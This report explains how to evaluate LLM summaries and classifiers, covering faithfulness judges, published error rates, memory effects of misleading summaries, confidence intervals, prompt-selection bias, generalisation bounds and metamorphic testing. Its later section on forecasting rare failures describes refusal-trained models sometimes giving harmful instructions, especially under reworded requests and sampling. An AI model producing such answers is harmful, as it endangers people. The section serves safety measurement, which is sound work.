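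GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86% to 90% and Gemini's from 88% to 96% when measured against the revised QAGS-C labels. The revision method explains some of this rise. The researchers reconsidered only labels that at least one model had contradicted, so they could not find mistakes that both models shared with the original annotators. When both models contradicted a label, changing it could only raise their scores. The two adjudicators also saw the models' reasons but none for the original label. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, they settled the case by a vote of five, with two votes coming from the models.

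An independent panel that had not seen the reasons would have better tested how many labels were wrong. But pointing annotators to exact words is a fair way to help them, since anyone can look for those words in the article. In 34 of the 41 disputed QAGS-C cases, the final label was that the summary contained unsupported content, which is consistent with the original annotators having overlooked details. Those annotators were three experts who judged each sentence separately, and a summary passed only if a majority accepted every sentence. Sentence-by-sentence checks therefore reduce the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe but do not produce a reliable reference.

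The two judges also failed in different ways. In 11 of the 41 cases, GPT-5 Mini alone accepted the summary, and the adjudicators rejected its answer every time. Gemini flagged many more problems, and the adjudicators upheld most of them. Malin and colleagues cite several studies in which judge models likewise called texts faithful too often.

Switching judges may double or halve the measured error rate even though the summaries stay the same. If the supplier uses a judge, it needs to compare the judge's verdicts with careful human checks on a sample of its own summaries. It could then also correct the error total for the judge's mistakes. Choosing the judge that best matches existing human verdicts is risky if those verdicts came from overall impressions, because a judge that passes a summary with a single false sentence would then match them better than a stricter judge.

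### Published error rates

Error rates reported in newspapers often combine several kinds of error. In a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 responses about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. TV Technology's *Major Study Finds High Levels of Mistakes in AI-Generated News Summaries* reports that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem.

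The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of all responses and 72% of Gemini's. Crediting a claim to the wrong broadcaster is a serious mistake, but it cannot happen when a user supplies a single document and asks for a summary. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would misreport the engineer's note. On the BBC's own assessments, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37% in this one.

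### Twenty summaries of a collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, counted omissions as well as false statements. They used two 25-second animated clips made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips differ only in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.

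SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed account of the study, names the models as ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model summarised each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt required a factual and neutral account of at least 300 words that included everything essential but no speculation or invented facts.

Every summary contained between 7 and 21 errors, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The researchers had listed 19 central details of the event, and the average summary left out 51.6% of them, or about ten. One summary stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* breaks the results down by model:

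| Error | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of central details omitted | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Summaries with a critical inaccuracy | 30% | 100% |
| Summaries with invented additions | 70% | 50% |

The instruction to include everything essential clearly did not work, even though 300 words are plenty for 25 seconds of film. The minimum length may even have led the models to pad their accounts with other cars and pedestrians that weren't there, but there is no way to tell without a shorter version of the prompt for comparison.

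Two things limit what these results show about summaries of documents. First, a model has to recognise what happens in a film before it can decide what to report, and a model that wrote that the pedestrian stayed off the road had probably failed to see the collision. A model given the sentence "the car hit a pedestrian" could not make that mistake. Second, 20 summaries of two nearly identical clips are close to 20 attempts at one event. They show that both models failed consistently on this event, but even hundreds more attempts at the same clips would not show how often the models fail on other films.

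News reports overstated the study's findings, as careless summaries do. The study used only summaries of videos, written by two models, but The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) describes it as covering summaries of articles too and testing "several" models. Participants took their memory test just after reading, but TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* opens by stating that such summaries can alter memory permanently.

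### Asking a model not to leave things out

An experiment with short answers gives some idea of what instructions can do about omissions. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), the model's stored notes described the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and the user asked for a simple answer. The researchers recorded how often the answer lacked information the user needed for the decision at hand. They then tried two remedies. The first was a single added sentence about details left out. In the second, the model listed the points the user had to know, without seeing the notes about the user, and then wrote the answer.

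| Model | Answers lacking needed information | With the added sentence | With a list of essential points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Haiku | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The added sentence mostly led the models to flag missing information rather than supply it. The share of Gemini's answers that omitted needed information without warning fell from 54% to 5%, but 58% of its answers still left the information out. Such a warning mainly helps readers who can go back to the source.

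The list of essential points restored more of the content but required a second call to the model. The outputs were answers to questions, not summaries, so the gains may not carry over. The procedure is easy to copy, though. The supplier could have a model list everything in an engineer's report that bears on safety, then write the summary from the report and the list. Once a person has checked the list, it would also show which summaries left something out.

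### Changed emphasis in product reviews

Changed emphasis is harder to score than omissions and false statements, which can be counted. One way to study it is through its effect on readers. *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, from Live Science, describes a project in which six language models processed 1,000 reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews, among other texts. The researchers measured how far a summary's tone differed from its source's and how much the models relied on the beginning of a text. People who read positive summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews.

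That gap of 31 points is large, but it applies to positive summaries. To know the average effect of summaries on readers, a user also needs to know how often a model shifts the tone and in which direction. The participants also reported what they would do and spent no money. ScienceBlog's *chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes an experiment in which participants chose between two makers of the same household product. One review had a summary with a more positive tone, and the other kept its original tone. Participants chose the product with the more positive summary more often and would pay 4.5% more for it.

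A claim-by-claim check would pass many summaries that change the tone of their source. If a reviewer wrote that a kettle boils fast but leaks, a summary saying only that it boils fast would pass, because the review supports that claim. To catch the change in tone, the supplier could have people rate the tone of sources and summaries separately, without telling them which summary belongs to which source, and compare the ratings.

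### When the summary changes what the reader remembers

Organisations that use summaries often rely on someone who knows the original to spot mistakes. Sim and colleagues tested whether a witness can do this. Participants watched one of the two clips, then 24 to 48 hours later read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. The design follows a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues misled people about the same two signs.

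According to SmarterArticles, the researchers created the misleading summaries by editing model output so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. Of the 328 participants analysed, those who read an accurate summary got the sign right 83.6% of the time, and those who read a misleading one 44.8%. Both groups still remembered details that the summary didn't mention. For instance, 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct.

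TecnoAndroid concludes that more than half of the misled participants acquired a false memory. That overstates the result, because 16.4% of the people with an accurate summary also chose the wrong sign. Even the 38.8 percentage-point difference between the groups combines two effects, because a misleading summary can replace a correct memory and an accurate one can help people who had forgotten the sign.

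Misled participants who believed that software had written the summary were not statistically significantly more likely to answer correctly than those who believed that a professional had written it. The proportions were 46.3% and 43.4%, respectively.

The experiment did not test the models' most common error, which was omitting the collision. A reader who saw a man knocked down might well notice that omission. A wrong road sign in the summary is easier to miss, and it is the kind of small, plausible mistake that a human check is supposed to catch.

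An experiment with written sources found a weaker effect. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* describes how 180 people read a news article and, after a short distraction, read an AI summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot or did neither. Some summaries and some chatbots mixed false details with true ones. People who discussed the article with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Those who read the misleading summary had slightly more than those who read an accurate one or nothing at all, but the difference could have been due to chance.

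Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The timing also differed, since Sim's participants read their summaries a day or two after the film, which is closer to how people use summaries of meetings and interviews. Loftus and colleagues had found that false information does more harm when it comes shortly before the test than right after the event. Someone who has to approve a summary of a meeting or interview would be safer comparing it with the recording or transcript than with their memory, which reading the summary may already have changed.

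## What a test score supports statistically

A reference label or a faithfulness check settles a single case, but the energy supplier wants to know about all the complaints and reports that nobody will check. The usual argument from tested cases to untested ones has three premises:

1. The test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model will meet in use.
2. The supplier fixed the prompt before seeing how it did on those inputs.
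3. The labels are right.

If all three hold, the error rate in the test is an estimate of the average error rate in use. The estimate from any one sample may be too high or too low, but the estimates from many samples would average out to the true rate.

### Exchangeability

The first premise can be weakened a little. The test inputs and the later inputs only need to be exchangeable, which means that swapping them around would not change their joint probability. If z_1 to z_N are all the complaints, tested and untested, then for every reordering π:

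P(z_1, z_2, …, z_N) = P(z_π(1), z_π(2), …, z_π(N))

Exchangeability makes every set of 200 of these complaints equally likely to be the test set. If the model gets 10% of all these complaints wrong, most sets of 200 contain about 20 errors and very few contain none. A test with no errors is therefore strong evidence against a 10% error rate.

This argument does not depend on how the model works. It applies equally to a human clerk or a batch of light bulbs, so it holds even for a model whose billions of parameters nobody can interpret.

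Whether exchangeability holds depends on where the test cases come from. A historian with a thousand letters can guarantee it by drawing 200 of them at random. The supplier has no way to sample next month's complaints, so it has to assume that they will be like the old ones, and a new meter or a cold winter could make that false. Even among old complaints, a convenient sample may mislead. If the supplier tests on one week's complaints and a quarter of them concern the same power cut, the score is mostly evidence about that week.

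The third premise is easier to give up, because even if some labels are wrong, the score still estimates how often the model will agree with labels of the same kind.

### The width of the estimate

Suppose the model gets 190 of 200 complaints right, a score of 95%. If its true accuracy is p, scores on random samples of n cases have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed score:

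|0.95 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

The 95% interval runs from about 91% to 97%. The "95%" describes the method. If the supplier drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Four times as many cases would roughly halve the width, so 760 right out of 800 gives about 93% to 96%. The number of untested complaints hardly matters, because a random sample of 200 gives about as precise an estimate for a million complaints as for ten thousand.

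The precision of a score for a rare category depends on the number of test cases in that category. In the supplier's earlier test on 1,000 complaints, the model classified 930 correctly, which gives an interval for accuracy of about 91% to 94%. But only 50 of those complaints were Safety complaints, and the model found 40 of them, so the interval for sensitivity runs from 67% to 89%. The model might be missing anywhere from a ninth to a third of Safety complaints. Narrowing that range by random sampling is slow, because the supplier has to label about 20 complaints to find each new Safety complaint.

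### No failures in 300 cases

A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random cases contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 300 cases and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million inputs. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

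The true rate may be far lower than 1%, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the supplier would need three million labelled cases without a failure. Random testing can show that a model is usually right with a modest number of labelled cases, but showing that it almost never fails in some dangerous way usually takes more than a supplier can afford to label.

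### Choosing a prompt on the cases that score it

The second premise fails when the supplier picks its prompt using scores on the test cases. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 200 complaints, and all 20 are truly 90% accurate. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 94%. An ordinary confidence interval around that score would run from about 90% to 97%, with the true accuracy at its lower end.

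This effect is called the winner's curse. Fang and colleagues point out that it comes from the selection alone, since the model's parameters never change.

Independent errors are close to the worst case. Prompts for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult complaints, and luck that all the prompts share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If half the variance in the scores is shared, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 93%.

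Usually the prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. Let s be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e the standard deviation of the luck that is particular to each prompt. If both follow normal distributions, the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is:

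s² / (s² + e²)

If the supplier's prompts truly differed by about 1 point and chance shifted their scores by 2.1 points, the winning prompt would keep only about 18% of its lead on new complaints. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 cases, the share of the lead that remained ranged from 1% to 51%.

### Measured gaps after automatic optimisation

Some programs do this selection automatically. A language model writes new versions of a prompt, and the program scores them on a set of cases, keeps the better ones and repeats the cycle. Hu and Tang ran such loops and then scored the resulting prompts on 600 fresh cases. In their main experiment, which they planned in advance, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. When the loop reused 16 cases for selection, the final score exceeded accuracy on the fresh cases by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256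 cases, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

They then started a newer Qwen model from an already good instruction and also tested GEPA, a published prompt optimiser. The table shows average gains in percentage points when the programs had 16 cases for selection.

| Method and task | Gain on the 16 selection cases | Gain on 600 fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen loop, 50 types of question | 12.5 | −2.2 |
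| Qwen loop, bank customers' queries | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA, 50 types of question | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, bank customers' queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, school mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

The Qwen loops appeared to achieve a large improvement but achieved none. With 256 cases, however, they reported gains of 5.4 and 3.3 points, of which 4.3 and 1.8 were real. GEPA's figures show only that the score the optimiser uses for selection is a bad estimate of what it has achieved. They do not discredit GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

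A larger selection set made the reported scores more accurate but did not always lead to a better prompt. In the main experiment, it clearly helped with sorting questions but made no significant difference in mathematics. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the selection set, perhaps because scoring each prompt on fewer cases left time to try many more prompts.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a smaller average gap. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five sets of tasks, using some of the development cases to choose the final version. Across 17 rewritten prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on those cases and 5.2 points on the test set. The gap was much larger for one model on a legal task, deciding whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. That model went from 19 to 24 correct out of 25 development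 cases, or from 76% to 96%, but only from 35 to 36 out of 49 test cases. With the rewritten prompt, it got seven more test cases right but six others wrong that it had previously got right.

They also measured what happens when test cases leak into the optimisation. An earlier version of their program raised accuracy on 64 hearsay cases from 68.8% to 73.4% without access to those cases. When it received the same 64 cases as feedback, accuracy on them reached 95.3%. The higher figure is not evidence of a better classifier, because the program could write rules to fit those particular cases.

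A very small development set can hide a difference between two prompts or make a worse prompt look better. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim both got 16 of 24 development cases right, but differed by 8.3 points on 120 other cases. *BayesPO* (2026) describes a program that optimised prompts on six examples. On two tasks the new prompt did much better on the test set, but on a third, accuracy fell from 81% to 49%, probably because the program had added a rule about length that happened to fit the six examples.

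Optimising prompts does not always produce a gap between results on the data used to refine them and results on held-out data. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) reports no noticeable difference between the 150 hospital notes used to refine a set of prompts and 150 notes kept aside. However, the study measured how far different prompts agreed with each other, and prompts can agree on wrong answers.

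With larger pools of cases, choosing the highest-scoring prompt usually inflates its score only slightly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for eleven models on exam questions in mathematics and law. On the questions used to choose it, the winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure, depending on the subject and the optimiser. Part of that gap exists because the winner really is better, since the reference figure is the expected score from picking almost at random among the shortlisted prompts. A prompt that scores 35% is only 5% more likely to be picked than one that scores 30%. They also repeatedly picked a winner on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Those scores averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the full set, and this difference is a better measure of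 how much luck inflated the winning score.

The simplest remedy is a separate test set. Hu and Tang found that even 64 fresh cases, used to score both the first and the last prompt, removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains people hope to measure, so a few hundred cases would be better. If the supplier reads the test errors, improves the prompt and tests again on the same complaints, those complaints have become development cases and no longer provide a separate test. Testing on fresh cases of the same kind also doesn't show how the prompt will do on a different kind, where optimised prompts may do worse, as *TextReg* (2026) notes.

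### Bounds that cover every prompt at once

Sometimes there are no fresh cases, and the supplier has only the score that it used to choose the prompt. It can still limit how misleading that score is. For one prompt fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score on n random cases differs from the true accuracy by ε or more:

P(|score − accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

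With K prompts, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most K times as large. Setting this to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for ε gives:

ε = √(ln(2K/d) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − d, all K scores are within ε of their true values, including the winner's, however the supplier chose the winner. The same bound applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. The table uses d = 0.05 and, for the last row, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

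| Prompts the supplier might choose | Largest gap with 200 cases | Cases needed for a gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 points | about 740 |
| 20 | 12.9 points | about 1,340 |
| Every possible prompt of 100 tokens | 165 points | about 217,000 |

The gap for a single prompt is wider than the confidence interval above because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold whatever the true accuracy is. Going from 1 prompt to 20 adds only about 3 points to the gap, since the number of prompts, K, appears inside a logarithm.

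But K has to include every prompt the supplier might have ended up with, which can be far more than it tried. If the supplier wrote 20 prompts before seeing any results, K is 20. If it wrote each new version after reading the errors of the last one, different errors would have led to different prompts, and the only safe count may be every prompt of that length. There are 50,000^100 prompts of 100 tokens, which gives a possible gap of 165 points, more than the 100 points a score can be off by.

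Most of those prompts are gibberish that nobody would write. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use this fact to get much tighter bounds. A simplified version of their argument divides the failure probability d unequally. Instead of giving each prompt an equal share, it gives each a share of d × P, where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of that prompt. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total chance of failure is still at most d. For a prompt with probability P, the gap is then at most:

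ε = √((ln(1/P) + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

If every prompt has the same probability, 1/K, this formula reduces to the earlier one. The largest gap is much smaller for a prompt in natural language. Suppose the language model gives each token of a 100-token prompt an average probability of about one in seven. Then ln(1/P) is about 195, compared with 1,082 for ln K. With 10,000 cases, the largest gap falls from 23 points to 10. With 200 cases, it falls from 165 to 70, which is still useless. The supplier must not look at the labelled cases when choosing the language model that assigns these probabilities.

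Akinwande and colleagues tested a more refined version of this bound on image classifiers that take a short text for each category and pick the one that best matches the picture. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, hand-written prompts had an error rate of 24.3% on the images used for the calculation and 25.6% on fresh ones. The bound on the error rate was 31.9% when calculated with the language model's probabilities and 44.8% without them. They also built prompts word by word to fit a set of labelled pictures. As they deliberately mislabelled more of these pictures, accuracy fell even on the set the prompts were built to fit, which suggests that short prompts have little capacity to memorise wrong labels.

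These results help explain why people with plenty of labelled cases can adjust prompts for a long time and seldom do much worse on new cases. This mostly stops being true when there are few labelled cases. When the same researchers used only 20 pictures for each of ten categories, the chosen prompts had an error rate of 2.0% on those 200 pictures and 13.8% on new ones. The bound was 63.4%, which was correct but far too loose to rely on. The bound also assumes that the classifier was not originally trained on the labelled pictures, which the researchers could not check.

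In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to make the bound useful with a few hundred cases by telling the language model what the task was before it assigned probabilities to prompts. With the introduction "We are trying to find classification labels for hate speech detection", the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" became about 300,000 times more probable than with no introduction. They then used 150 to 300 labelled comments to search for prompts that minimised the bound. The search produced "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 11.2% on new comments and a bound of 46.8%. Without the introduction, the best bound was 88.2%.

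A guaranteed error rate of at most 46.8% is barely better than tossing a coin when there are only two answers, and Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is too weak to be useful alone. Their search may still have a practical benefit. Compared with the prompt their search found, a long, detailed prompt chosen only for its score made fewer errors on the cases used for selection (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on new comments (14.1% against 11.2%), although the difference on new comments could be due to chance.

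Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that guaranteeing accurate test scores for every possible model and every prompt up to a given length requires the number of cases to grow in proportion to that length, apart from smaller terms. Every prompt's score is close to its true value if there are many more cases than tokens. With too few cases, there exists a model for which some prompt does well on the sample and fails almost everywhere else. By their formula, with a 50,000-token vocabulary and 200 cases, a prompt of about 80 tokens is long enough for its sample score and true value to differ by at least 90 points for some model.

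They built that model to memorise, so the result does not show that ordinary models behave this way. It does show that no general proof can guarantee that a long prompt chosen on a small sample will generalise. Any better guarantee must rely on some fact about the model or the prompt, such as the prompt being ordinary language. The paper describes its bound as the first result on generalisation for prompting, but Akinwande and colleagues published one three years earlier.

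None of these bounds can replace fresh cases for the supplier. Two hundred random complaints, labelled and used only once, give an interval about 6 points wide, regardless of the prompt's length or how many versions came before it.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

The rule of three uses only whether the model passed each test case. When the model's answers are sampled at random, an input that passed once may still fail one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of failure and use it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

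They start from the queries with the highest failure probabilities, because much of the risk usually comes from them. If p is a query's failure probability, they convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

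For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.001 (10^−3), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01 (10^−2). Making the query ten times rarer has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If the line continues, the exponent is −1.33 for one query in 10,000, a probability of about 0.05, and −0.89 for one in 100,000, a probability of about 0.13. The supplier would then expect 100,000 queries to include one on which the model fails about one time in eight, although no query in the test had a failure probability close to that.

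Many small probabilities also add up. If n queries have failure probabilities p_1 to p_n and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

With 100,000 queries and a failure probability of one in 100,000 for each, this is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, which the models were trained to refuse. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

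An estimate within a factor of ten is useful when there is no other, but it means that when the forecast is one in 1,000, the actual probability may be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. In most of the experiments, "failure" meant producing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability can be calculated without generating any text, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the highest failure probability would exceed one half.

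The experiment closest to classification used questions with two possible answers and gave the model different background instructions each time. A failure meant that the model favoured the undesirable answer, giving it a probability above one half. When a test contained no failures, the forecast of the failure rate was off by a factor of about 11 on average. A supplier could try something similar by recording the probability that the model gives to the wrong categories for each labelled Safety complaint, though none of these studies tested the method on that kind of task.

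Sampling whole answers is expensive when failures are rare. If the model fails on a query one time in 10,000, then 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing no failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by sampling from an altered version of the model that fails more often. They then give each answer x a weight equal to its probability under the original model, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered one, q(x). With k samples, and h(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

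(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

If the altered model fails one time in ten, 500 samples will contain about 50 failures. If each failure is a thousand times less likely under the original model, the original model's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. In experiments, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method worked for both harmful answers and invented facts, though the test on invented facts used only 20 questions.

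Testing a single answer per query can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave its most probable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, 74% of the requests produced at least one. A failure probability measured for one wording of a request is also poor evidence about the probability for another. For one request to the same model, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to about one in 700.

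Angell and colleagues get round this by measuring many wordings. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test, and used these to forecast the highest failure probability among the rest. Almost every request had versions in both groups, so the experiment showed that the forecast was accurate for new wordings of familiar requests but did not test it on unfamiliar requests. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which companies do not provide for most hosted models, and relies on a judge model to detect failures.

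Both methods keep the first premise of the ordinary argument, that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they warn that people who want a model to misbehave will change their requests until something works. The forecasts extrapolate from the sample only to larger numbers of similar inputs. If a new meter causes a kind of complaint that the supplier has never received, the ten highest scores from its old complaints can't be used to predict how the model will handle it.

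## Test suites built from hand-picked cases

A sample of old complaints can't include a kind that nobody has sent yet, but the supplier can write its own. It might write ten about scorched sockets, or ten that rant about a bill and mention a smell of gas in the last line, and check how the model classifies them. If one complaint in 1,000 mentions a gas leak only at the end of a rant, a random test set of 200 has an 82% chance of including none (0.999^200).

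The drawback is that such results don't give the failure rate in use, which is an average over all kinds of complaint:

failure rate in use = s_1 × f_1 + s_2 × f_2 + … + s_k × f_k

Here s_i is the share of complaints of kind i, and f_i is how often the model fails on that kind. Suppose the model misses the gas leak in four of the ten rants. That is rough evidence that f is about 40% for such messages, but it is no evidence about s. The fault would cause about 400 missed leaks per million complaints if such messages make up one complaint in 1,000, and about 20,000 if they make up one in 20.

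The pass rate of a whole suite is even less informative, because it depends on which cases the author chose. The supplier could raise it from 60% to 96% by adding 90 easy complaints, without improving the model.

### The three test types of CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted software testing methods into a widely copied scheme called CheckList. The tester first lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events. For each ability, the tester writes up to three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases the model must get right. An invariance test edits a text in a way that should not change the answer. A directional expectation test edits a text in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

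A small suite for the supplier's classifier might look like this:

| Type | Complaint | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The kitchen smells of gas. | None | Safety |
| Minimum functionality | Your engineer fixed the leak and the smell of gas has gone. Now refund my call-out fee. | None | Billing |
| Invariance | You took my June payment twice. | "June" becomes "July" | Same category |
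| Invariance | The power has been off in Leeds since noon. | "Leeds" becomes "Cardiff" | Same category |
| Invariance | I still haven't had my refund. | "refund" becomes "refnud" | Same category |
| Directional expectation | My bill is £40 too high. | Add "The meter is hot and smells of burning." | Category becomes Safety |
| Directional expectation | Nobody has come to repair my boiler. | Add "We feel dizzy when it is on." | Probability of Safety does not fall |

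Templates can turn one idea into many cases. A program can produce 120 versions of the second complaint by combining three ways of writing "the smell has gone", four dangers and ten requests for money. These versions are so alike that a single fault in the model may make it fail all of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment-detection products that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in 2019. All three failed at least 90% of simple cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should not count as negative. When the researchers changed the place named in a tweet, Google's product changed its answer 20.8% of the time. When they added an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, the score from Google's product became noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time.

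Those products are too old to indicate how current models would perform, but the study also shows how far a test suite can differ from ordinary use. BERT, an early language model that the researchers had trained on film reviews, correctly classified 91.5% of real review sentences containing a negation. It failed 84.8% of the invented sentences with the negation at the end, which few film critics presumably write. A user sorting film reviews could rely on the first figure, but one whose customers often wrote "but it wasn't" would need to know the second.

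### Testing without labels

The invariance and directional tests are examples of metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two or more outputs. Software engineers proposed the technique in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that combine it with language models.

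If two complaints belong in the same category and the model puts them in different ones, at least one of its answers is wrong. The tester doesn't have to know which, so the supplier can run the test on every complaint in its archive without anyone labelling them. If the model gives different answers within 20% of the pairs, at least 10% of its answers across all the pairs are wrong, because each pair with different answers contains at least one error.

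*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a program that automates the procedure. In one test, GPT-4o received the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and had to name a feature that glaciers form, using only that sentence. It correctly answered "unknown". When the program inserted random spaces into the text, the model answered "cirque".

The three researchers had already used the program for a large study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They tried 36 relations on GPT-4 and two open models, using tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions about a text. The outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of the more than 561,000 tests.

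Because these texts came from labelled collections, the researchers could also check what the method missed. The original answer was wrong and the outputs broke the relation in about 10% of the tests. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, so metamorphic testing failed to flag nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers. A model that misreads a text often misreads an altered version in the same way. For example, a model that files a double charge under Other in both June and July passes the supplier's first invariance test.

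In another 11% of the tests, the outputs broke the relation although the original answer was right. Some of these were false alarms, and others were faults that the labels could not have revealed, since the labels covered only the original texts.

### When the altered text deserves a different answer

A metamorphic test is reliable only if its assumption about the two texts is correct. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 of the broken relations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

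The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the text too much or too little. For example, the program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so the reader has to guess the word. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I may answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are right. The comparison problem largely disappears in classification, where a program only has to check whether two labels match.

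Repeating a test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. The researchers reran each failed test nine times. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly altered text. When an alteration changes the correct answer, a good model will keep giving the new answer and so keep failing the test.

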